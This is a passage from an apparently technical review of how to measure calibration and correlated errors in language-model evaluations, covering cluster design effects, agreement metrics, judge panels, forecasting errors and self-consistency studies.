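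Like the ordinary bootstrap, the cluster bootstrap biases ECE upward when the true error is small, because it draws some clusters more than once. To test whether ECE is larger than chance would produce, it is safer to simulate correlated outcomes assuming the agent is calibrated.

To test whether recalibration works on new repositories, an evaluator has to hold out whole repositories, just as she holds out whole domains, because errors in two halves of one repository are correlated. Calleo makes the same point about random splits of test questions in studies of expert judgment, and recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split.

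### When several models attempt the same tasks

Many studies give the same tasks to several models, which makes two overlapping sets of clusters. Each trial shares its task with the other models' attempts and its model with that model's other attempts. With $S$ tasks, $K$ models, a correlation $r_S$ between trials on the same task and $r_K$ between trials by the same model, the derivation above gives

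$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (K-1)\,r_S + (S-1)\,r_K.$$

For 100 tasks and 10 models, with $r_S = 0.3$ and $r_K = 0.05$, the design effect is $1 + 2.7 + 4.95 = 8.65$. For a claim about language models in general, the 1,000 trials are therefore equivalent to about 116 independent ones. The correlation within a model is small, but it adds the most to the design effect because each trial shares its model with 99 others. If the claim covers only these ten models, the last term drops out and the trials are equivalent to about 270 independent ones.

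The evaluator computes one variance clustered by task and another clustered by model, adds them, and subtracts the ordinary variance because the sum counts it twice.

Shared tasks are an advantage for comparing two models. The variance of the difference between their gaps is

$$\text{Var}(G_A - G_B) = \text{Var}(G_A) + \text{Var}(G_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(G_A, G_B),$$

so positive correlation makes the comparison more precise. If each gap has a standard error of 0.023 and their correlation is 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 0.023, compared with 0.032 if the models had attempted separate tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, allows for this when it estimates how many questions a comparison needs. The user supplies the fraction of questions on which shared difficulty links the two models' results, a quantity that evaluators have to measure from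 the models' errors.

### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample, so they need many clusters. *GYROval*, citing Cameron and Miller, gives about 50 as the usual minimum. It treats models as the clusters when the aim is to rank models, and reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time.

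*Position* (2025) argues against normal approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, and finds that intervals from clustered standard errors also fail in small clustered evaluations. It proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, and a concentration parameter controls how much these rates vary around an overall rate. If the rates follow a beta distribution with concentration $\delta$, the correlation within a cluster is $1/(1+\delta)$, so $r = 0.2$ corresponds to $\delta = 4$. The model accounts for uncertainty about this parameter instead of fixing it at a single estimate, so with very few clusters the result depends noticeably on the prior.

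A simpler option for clusters of similar size is to average $d_i$ within each cluster and run a t-test on the averages. With eight repositories, the gap must exceed 2.36 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. A test that used 1.96 would reject about 9% of calibrated agents, even if the eight averages were normally distributed. The 2.36 threshold also applies to a benchmark with eight domains when the claim is about new domains.

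In the worst case, all the trials belong to one cluster. A fault in the grading program or a search engine outage on the day of the test can push every outcome in the same direction. The trials would then agree closely, and the estimated correlation within smaller clusters could be near zero. Calleo shows that a shift common to all the questions cannot be distinguished from bias in the expert without outside information, such as earlier values of the same quantities. For an agent, getting outside information means repeating the test on another day, with a different grader or with newly collected tasks.

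## Measuring whether models make the same errors

The example of ten models attempting the same 100 tasks assumed a correlation of 0.3 between trials on one task. Several researchers have measured how often real models fail on the same items, mostly using single questions rather than agent tasks. They report different measures, and two models' errors can look closely related by one measure and almost independent by another.

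### Four measures from one table

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, and each model gets 20 wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 12 |
| A wrong | 12 | 8 |

The models fail together on 8 questions and choose the same wrong option on 6 of them. If their errors were independent, they would fail together on about 4.

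The two models give the same wrong answer on 6 of the 8 questions they both get wrong, an agreement rate of 0.75. Two models that picked among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. This measure ignores how often the models fail together, so a pair that failed together only once, with the same wrong answer, would score 1. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) multiplies it by the rate of joint failure among questions that at least one model gets wrong. Here that rate is 8/32, or 0.25, and the product is 0.19. This means that on 19% of the questions that at least one model gets wrong, both give the same wrong answer, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

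The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, with 1 for an error. With error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$,

$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_A e_B}{\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}} = \frac{0.08 - 0.04}{0.16} = 0.25.$$

Phi doesn't account for which wrong option a model chose. It also depends on the models' error rates. If model A were wrong on 20% of questions and model B on 5%, phi couldn't exceed 0.46 even if A missed every question that B missed.

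The tetrachoric correlation tries to remove that dependence. It assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on every question and fails when the score falls below a cutoff. For an error rate of 20% the cutoff is −0.84. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation $\rho$ between the two hidden scores that would produce the observed joint failures:

$$\Phi_2(-0.84,\,-0.84;\,\rho) = 0.08,$$

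where $\Phi_2$ is the probability that both scores fall below their cutoffs. The solution is about 0.44. If both models improved until each failed on only 5% of questions, and the hidden correlation stayed at 0.44, phi would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17. The weakness of this measure is its assumption about hidden scores, which a single table of two models can't test.

The all-fail rate is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. For the two models in the table, it is 8%. For three or more models, calculating it requires a record of which models got each question wrong, because the pairwise tables don't determine it.

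| Measure | Value here | If errors were independent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.75 | 0.33, if wrong options are equally tempting | How often both are wrong |
| Phi | 0.25 | 0 | Which wrong answer each model gave |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.44 | 0 | The same, and any dependence unlike that of normal scores |
| All-fail rate | 8% | 4% | Questions that most models, but not all, get wrong |

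### Shared difficulty and shared causes

Two models can have correlated errors just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model fails independently on 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each model then has an error rate of 30%. Both fail on 13% of all questions, compared with the 9% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. Phi is therefore 0.19 for the whole set, even though it is zero within each half.

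A shared cause is different. If both models learned the same wrong date from a popular website, they will fail together on a question that nobody would call hard. With $F_A$ and $F_B$ equal to 1 for a failure and $D$ for the difficulty level, the law of total covariance separates the two:

$$\text{Cov}(F_A, F_B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(F_A, F_B \mid D)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[F_A \mid D],\, \mathbb{E}[F_B \mid D]\big).$$

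The right-hand term comes from difficulty. The other term is what remains among questions of equal difficulty, and a permutation test can detect it. The evaluator sorts the questions into difficulty levels. Within each level, she shuffles each model's errors among the questions independently of the other models. This keeps the number of errors each model makes at that level but breaks any link between the models' errors. She recomputes phi after each of several thousand such shuffles. If the observed phi is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the models share something that the difficulty levels don't capture.

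In the example, the shuffled values would average about 0.19, so the baseline for comparison is 0.19 rather than zero. The baseline can also be negative. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, shuffled each model's results within each of five levels of human accuracy. After shuffling, every model's average score on the paper's comparison index was negative, so an observed score of zero would have been above chance.

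When models fail together, the harm to someone who relies on their vote is the same whether the question was hard for all of them or they share a false belief. But a good confidence score could be lower on hard questions, while a shared false belief may not lower it at all.

### How far to trust a measure of difficulty

The test depends on accurate difficulty levels. These can come from people, but people and models don't always find the same questions hard. *RIDE* (2025) compared the human-assigned levels of 2,000 mathematics questions with the results of 35 models, and found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a question's level and the share of models that got it wrong. If an evaluator uses human-assigned levels, some of the remaining correlation between models' errors within a level may still come from differences in difficulty.

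Asking models to rate the difficulty of the items they classify works no better. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the models rated almost all the items as easy. Accounting for the ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the excess variance in the models' repeated judgments, and less than 15% for four of the six models with usable data.

A third option is to measure a question's difficulty by how many other models answer it correctly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of misleading hints, does this with four models, so each question gets a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In a test for shared errors, this measure can hide the errors the test is meant to detect. If all the models hold the same false belief, they all fail the question and it counts as very hard, and shuffling errors among questions that every model fails changes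 nothing.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that the measured correlation between models' errors depends on which other models are in the data. They studied 57 classifiers trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should make similar mistakes. The researchers estimated each case's difficulty from the classifiers' own results, then looked for correlation that difficulty didn't explain. With only the random forests in the data, they found almost none, because the method treated the cases the forests all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared once they added other kinds of classifier that got some of those cases right. Similarly, the errors of OpenAI's language models looked uncorrelated until the researchers added other companies' models.

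Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough notion of difficulty can explain away any correlation. With $m$ models, there are $2^m$ possible patterns of success and failure on a question. If each pattern is treated as its own "type" of question, knowing the type determines every model's result, so no correlation remains. They advise deciding beforehand, on theoretical grounds, what difficulty may explain, and then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. Human difficulty levels will often remove too little correlation and levels derived from similar models too much, so it would make sense to report results using both.

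### Error agreement on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models across two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

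Those baselines assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If three quarters of the wrong answers to a question go to one option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, two models that err independently will agree 59% of the time ($0.75^2 + 2 \times 0.125^2$), which is almost exactly the Helm average. Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline for each pair, estimated from how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincide on the same question. This baseline has the circularity described above, since all the models may favor an option only because they share a misconception. Human answers to the same questions would help distinguish a misleading option from a misconception shared by the models.

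A tempting wrong option can't explain the shared errors of every pair of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

More accurate models agreed more in their errors. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the agreement rates. On Helm, it predicts a rate of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate less, from 0.40 to 0.45, but a shared company adds 0.07 and a shared base architecture adds 0.08.

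The regression doesn't establish that models grow more alike as they improve. Accurate models fail on fewer questions, and those may be the ones with the most tempting wrong options or with mistakes in the answer key. Either would raise agreement even if the models had not become more similar in how they work. Comparing strong pairs and weak pairs on the same questions would be a better test.

Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from both leaderboards, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model $j$ is right on item $i$ as

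$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is and $a_i$ how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When they held $d_i$ at zero, the errors remained strongly correlated. When they let it vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. They don't conclude that Helm models err independently, since the models may be too similar for the method to tell shared errors from difficulty. The evidence for a shared cause is better on the Hugging Face leaderboard. A version with two kinds of ability split the models there into two clusters, which matched who had built them and not which subjects they were good at.

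Shared errors also distort calibration tests that use a model as the grader. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company grade the other models by comparing their answers with its own. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. If the same thing happened when a model graded an agent's trials, the agent's overconfidence would look smaller than it is.

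### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured phi for a panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

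The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and phi averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. Kohli turns this into a number of effective votes with the design-effect formula used above for trials, treating $k$ judges as one cluster:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would not raise the number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

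All nine judges were right on 290 items. If judges this accurate had erred independently, all nine would have been right on about 29. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected under independence. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Their verdict was therefore unanimous on 319 items, and it was right on 90.9% of those, compared with over 99.9% expected under independence.

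To test for a shared cause, Kohli shuffled errors within levels of human disagreement. The shuffled phi averaged 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came near 0.391. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and got 5.79 effective votes, which corresponds to a similarly low phi of about 0.08. Labels drawn at random share only the item, so this is roughly the correlation that an item's ambiguity to people produces by itself.

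The remaining 0.33 isn't necessarily a shared flaw, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. Kohli also simulated the majority vote of independent judges and found that difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy when the simulation used three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% when it used ten.

The answer key is another weak point. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge missed, fewer than half the people chose the "right" answer, so the judges may have shared a defensible reading. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, or a phi of about 0.30, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions, which accounted for 26 of the 51 failures.

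The result held up on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses:

| Test | Mean phi | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% |

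Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the MNLI figure. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### Why pairwise correlations can't give the all-fail rate

Effective votes summarize how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. They don't determine how often the majority is wrong, or how often everyone is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a proof with three models, which can be written out on four equally likely questions:

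| Question | Models that fail, case 1 | Models that fail, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both cases, each model fails on half the questions and each pair of models fails together on a quarter. Every phi and tetrachoric correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective votes. Measures computed only from pairs of models cannot distinguish the two cases, even though the all-fail rate is 0 in case 1 and 25% in case 2, and the majority is wrong on three questions in case 1 and on one in case 2.

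Chen tested 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 answered 330 of the competition problems in MATH-500, and all 67 failed on 17 of those (5.2%). Chen then computed the tetrachoric correlation for every pair of models, simulated 67 hidden normal scores with those correlations, and counted how often every score fell below its cutoff. The simulation predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of problems.

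With only 17 events, the 95% interval for the all-fail rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. It excludes the predicted 2.3%, but that prediction is uncertain too, since Chen estimated the correlations from the same 330 questions. A simpler version that gives every pair the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78 predicts 2.1%. Allowing for both sources of error, Chen estimates with 90% confidence that the true rate is 1.7 to 3.4 times that prediction. Wrongly treating phi, which averaged 0.53, as the correlation between hidden scores would have predicted 0.16% and made the observed rate look 32 times as high as predicted.

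Chen's explanation is that a few questions defeat every model at once. If this happens with probability $\pi$, and otherwise each of $m$ models fails independently with probability $\alpha$, the all-fail rate is

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m.$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%, and the rate never falls below 5%, however many models are added. Normal scores fitted to the pairs would instead predict a rate that keeps falling toward zero. Chen's data are consistent with this account, since the observed rate matched the normal-score prediction for two models but was about 2.5 times the predicted rate for all 67.

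The common cause may instead be a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects a valid format, either of which would make every model appear to fail the same problem. There is some reason to suspect this here, because the best of the 67 models solved only 83.6% of the problems, barely more than the 80% that the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B achieved on MATH-500 in the study by Li and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since the subsets and settings differ and Chen left out models that reason at length, but 17 problems are few enough to check by hand.

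*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and every model got the same five wrong. In two of these, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose something concrete instead. Of the other three, one required a document that wasn't in the prompt, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine. So perhaps two of the five were plain mistakes by the models. Across questions that some models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

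### The same questions without answer options

Answer options can hide that no model knows the answer. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is $0.75^{18}$, or about 0.6%. Without options, a model that doesn't know the answer will seldom guess it correctly.

Chen measured how often all models fail the same question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the answer options shown, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly, which puts the all-fail rate below about 3%. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. A panel of five models decided by majority whether each answer matched the reference, and no model graded its own answers. All 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of answers (12.7%, 95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%). For the 11 models in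 both versions, mean accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them.

The size of the change is uncertain. The all-fail rate is 24.1% if an answer counts as right only when all the judges accept it, and 3.8% if one judge is enough. The judges may also make the same mistakes as each other. The pool shrank from 52 models to 18, and the models in a smaller pool all fail together more often even if nothing else changes. On the other hand, Chen excluded questions for which any model's answer was missing, and these tended to be the hardest, so the rate on all 130 questions would probably have been higher.

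Giving models answer options doesn't reliably prevent them from all failing on the same item. Kohli's nine judges had only three labels to choose from, and all nine still failed on 5.1% of the items. Joint failure depends on whether the models that can't answer an item guess independently or pick the same wrong option. The version without options is more relevant to agents, since tasks like repairing software or writing a research report rarely come with a list of answers to choose from.

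### Forecasts that share an outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been resolved. A model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, $p - o$, with $o = 1$ for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

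Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because both models' errors are differences from the same outcome. If one forecaster says 0.3 to every question and another always says 0.6, their errors always differ by 0.3, so the correlation is 1, although the two have nothing in common but the questions.

Let $q$ be the best probability that anyone could give with a certain body of information, which includes everything the models know. A model's error is then $(p - q) + (q - o)$, its own mistake plus the part that nobody with that information could foresee. For models A and B,

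$$\text{Cov}(p_A - o,\; p_B - o) = \text{Cov}(p_A - q,\; p_B - q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)].$$

The last term is the unpredictability of the outcomes, and only the term before it measures shared mistakes. Suppose the unpredictability is 0.14, and each model's mistakes are independent of the other's, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between their errors is then $0.14/(0.14 + 0.04) = 0.78$, and each has a Brier score of 0.18. Spiro reports a correlation of 0.77 and Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18. Models with independent mistakes would produce about the same figures if the questions were that unpredictable.

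The outcomes probably weren't that unpredictable to a well-informed forecaster, since the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If the community was calibrated and knew everything the models knew, 0.084 measures how unpredictable the outcomes were given its information. The models' Brier scores and average errors imply a mean covariance of about 0.125 between their errors, so unforeseeable outcomes would account for two thirds of it, or about 0.52 of the 0.77 correlation. The rest would come from mistakes that the models shared. Some of those mistakes could come from lacking the same recent news, because the prompt contained only the question and its background.

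Spiro does address another problem, that the models may have seen some outcomes in training. After Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence, the mean correlation was 0.78. This doesn't remove the shared outcome from the errors. Comparing the models with human forecasters, whose errors Spiro says are typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, doesn't remove it either. That range comes from a 2014 paper, and people forecasting these same questions would also share the outcomes.

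Models can forecast the same outcome and still have weakly correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. Errors often had correlations above 0.95 within a group of similar models, but were weakly or even negatively correlated between groups, although all the models forecast the same case counts. The models' own mistakes must therefore have been large compared with the unpredictable part of the case counts.

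The models' average errors are better evidence of shared mistakes than the correlation is. All three of Spiro's models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this shared bias because it subtracts each model's mean error before comparing the rest. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) also found that language models asked separately for trading calls leaned toward expecting prices to rise. Averaging several models' forecasts doesn't cancel a bias they share.

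Spiro's data would allow a cleaner test of the rest, using the difference between each model's forecast and the community's forecast instead of the outcome. This would remove the shared outcome from the comparison and show whether the models depart from a good forecast in the same direction on the same questions.

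## Agreement as a confidence score

Developers often have no answer key for the work their models do, so they use agreement as a substitute. The system accepts an answer if, for example, ten samples from one model all give it or two models reach it separately. Some systems also use agreement to decide when to stop sampling or when to send a question to a more expensive model. The reasoning is that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so wrong answers should match less often than right ones. This reasoning fails when samples or models make the same mistake, as they often do.

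### Two models that agree

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right with probability $a = 0.8$. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are right with probability $a^2 + \rho a(1-a)$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2 + \rho a(1-a)$. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same answer, so

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)}{1 - 2(1-\rho)\,a(1-a)}.$$

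| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Models agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 80.8% | 87% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A developer who assumed independence would give every agreed answer a confidence of 0.94, resulting in an overconfidence gap of 0.07.

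Without labels, a developer can't detect this from the agreement rate. Two independent models that were each right 89% of the time would also agree 81% of the time, and their agreed answers would be right nearly 99% of the time. So a developer who assumed independence and estimated accuracy from agreement would be even more overconfident than one who assumed independence but knew the true accuracy.

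Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more wrong options. With four options, the two models' agreed answer would be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If most errors fall on the same wrong option, the advantage largely disappears.

### More samples of the same error

For a single model, let $s$ be the probability that it gives its most common answer to a question. With $K$ samples and a clear favorite, self-consistency estimates $s$ with a standard error of about

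$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{K}}.$$

When $s = 0.9$, the standard error is 0.095 for 10 samples, 0.042 for 50 and 0.009 for 1,000. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model repeats itself, which may have little to do with how often it is right.

A model might give the right answer 90% of the time on 80 questions, and the same wrong answer 90% of the time on another 20. With enough samples, its self-consistency would be 0.9 on all 100 questions, and its majority answer would be right on 80. The overconfidence gap would be 0.10 and the AUROC would be 0.5. Recalibration would lower its confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, but neither recalibration nor more sampling would show which 20 answers are wrong.

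Voting can lower the chance of a right answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this on 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

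*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fixed preference for a wrong answer is enough to explain why a model's samples agree on it. Five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families answered each question in four runs of 32 samples. Whenever the most common answer in a run was wrong, the researchers used the other three runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated new runs by drawing answers independently at those rates. They measured agreement in the simulated runs whose most common answer was also wrong. The simulations reproduced 100% to 106% of the real agreement in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The excess over 100% comes from estimating the rates from only three runs.

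This result is expected, because separate samples from one model with a fixed prompt and settings are independent by construction. It still confirms that samples can strongly agree on a wrong answer when they share only the question and the model.

### Half of the confident answers were wrong

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* is the largest of these studies, with 265,000 samples. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on 198 GPQA questions and 196 problems from the AIME mathematics contest. Each student wrote prompts, compared two conditions on the same questions and drew 50 samples per question in each condition. These are some of the GPQA results, with self-consistency treated as the confidence in the majority answer:

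| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean self-consistency | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Majority answer right | 40% | 52% | 58% | 48% |
| ECE | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Runs with self-consistency of at least 0.8 | 50% | 62% | 59% | 77% |
| Majority answer wrong in those runs | 50% | 36% | 28% | 48% |

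When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval 40% to 56%). The error rate over all runs was 52%, so high agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. These figures imply an error rate of about 65% in the remaining runs, which made up less than a quarter of the total.

Trials in this study are not independent because they share students and questions. Ding computed one set of intervals by resampling students, then questions within each student, and another by resampling only questions. Neither fully accounts for both kinds of dependence. Under both, however, the rank correlation between self-consistency and a correct majority answer was positive in all twelve groups of runs (three comparisons of two conditions, each on two benchmarks), ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

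Part of this weakness comes from the multiple-choice format. A model that doesn't know an answer will sometimes guess it, and no confidence score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives the resulting limit on AUROC. If a model has accuracy $a$, guesses succeed with probability $g$, and it knows a share $k = (a-g)/(1-g)$ of the answers, the best possible value is

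$$\frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-k)\,g}{a}.$$

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, with $a = 0.48$ and $g = 0.25$, the AUROC limit is 0.82. Zhang, Tang and colleagues computed an actual AUROC of 0.61 from Ding's data, so lucky guesses explain less than half of the gap between 0.61 and 1.

### Errors that came back

Many of the confident errors recurred when other students ran the same question. Ding counts a run as confidently wrong if self-consistency is at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples are right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run on 28% of the GPQA questions, and in at least one run on 50%. The "every run" condition is easy to meet because each question had only about 2.5 runs on average and some had just one. Some of the questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

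Yet a near-unanimous answer could change from one student to another. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the same question. The most common answer differed in 40% of the GPQA pairs. Even when at least 98% of the samples in one run agreed, the other run reached a different answer 17% of the time. A second set of 50 draws from the same distribution would almost never overturn such a majority, so the students' prompts or programs must have differed in ways that mattered, or OpenAI may have changed the model between runs. Self-consistency under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that another prompt would produce the same answer.

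Ding also tested the effect of reordering the answer options. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% in the original order to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was listed there. Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the agreement on GPQA reflects the position of the options.

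But position bias alone shouldn't have lowered accuracy so much, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling. The model may have memorized some answer letters, and with 48 questions, chance could explain part of the drop. An evaluator can stop position bias from inflating self-consistency by reshuffling the options for every sample.

None of the other confidence scores was clearly better. In the earlier comparison on 50 GPQA questions, self-consistency ranked answers best and stated confidence had the lowest average risk. That lower risk may not reflect a real advantage, because Ding's program could extract a number for only 39 of the 50 questions, and those appear to have been easier. The ECEs were 0.30 for self-consistency, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). A score based on the average rank of the three had an ECE of 0.13.

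Agreement was more useful for saving samples than for choosing a model. In a simulation with Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Sending questions with low agreement from a smaller model to a larger one gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%.

The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and don't reason at length before answering. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated part of the study with recorded versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were both 48% accurate, but GPT-4.1 again had higher self-consistency (0.89 against 0.82). This makes it less likely that an unrecorded version change caused GPT-4.1's overconfidence.

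### Newer and more accurate models

Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with 10 samples per question. When self-consistency was at least 0.8, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus was the most self-consistent, but Sonnet was slightly more accurate. With so few questions, these figures are rough.

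Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a much lower error rate on questions from finance exams and company reports. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question in its original form and in three altered versions, with changes such as reordered options, paraphrased text or added irrelevant details. Each set of four counts as one observation, with a consistency score between 0 and 1.

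| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of at least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The paper emphasizes that 60% of errors had high consistency, and that in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. But 90% of all observations had high consistency, so if consistency carried no information, about 90% of errors would have had it too. The 60% is therefore evidence that consistency helps identify correct answers. Accepting only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. The same filter cut GPT-4.1's error rate on GPQA by less than a tenth, to 48%. The error rate after filtering is much lower here mostly because these models got far fewer questions wrong to begin with.

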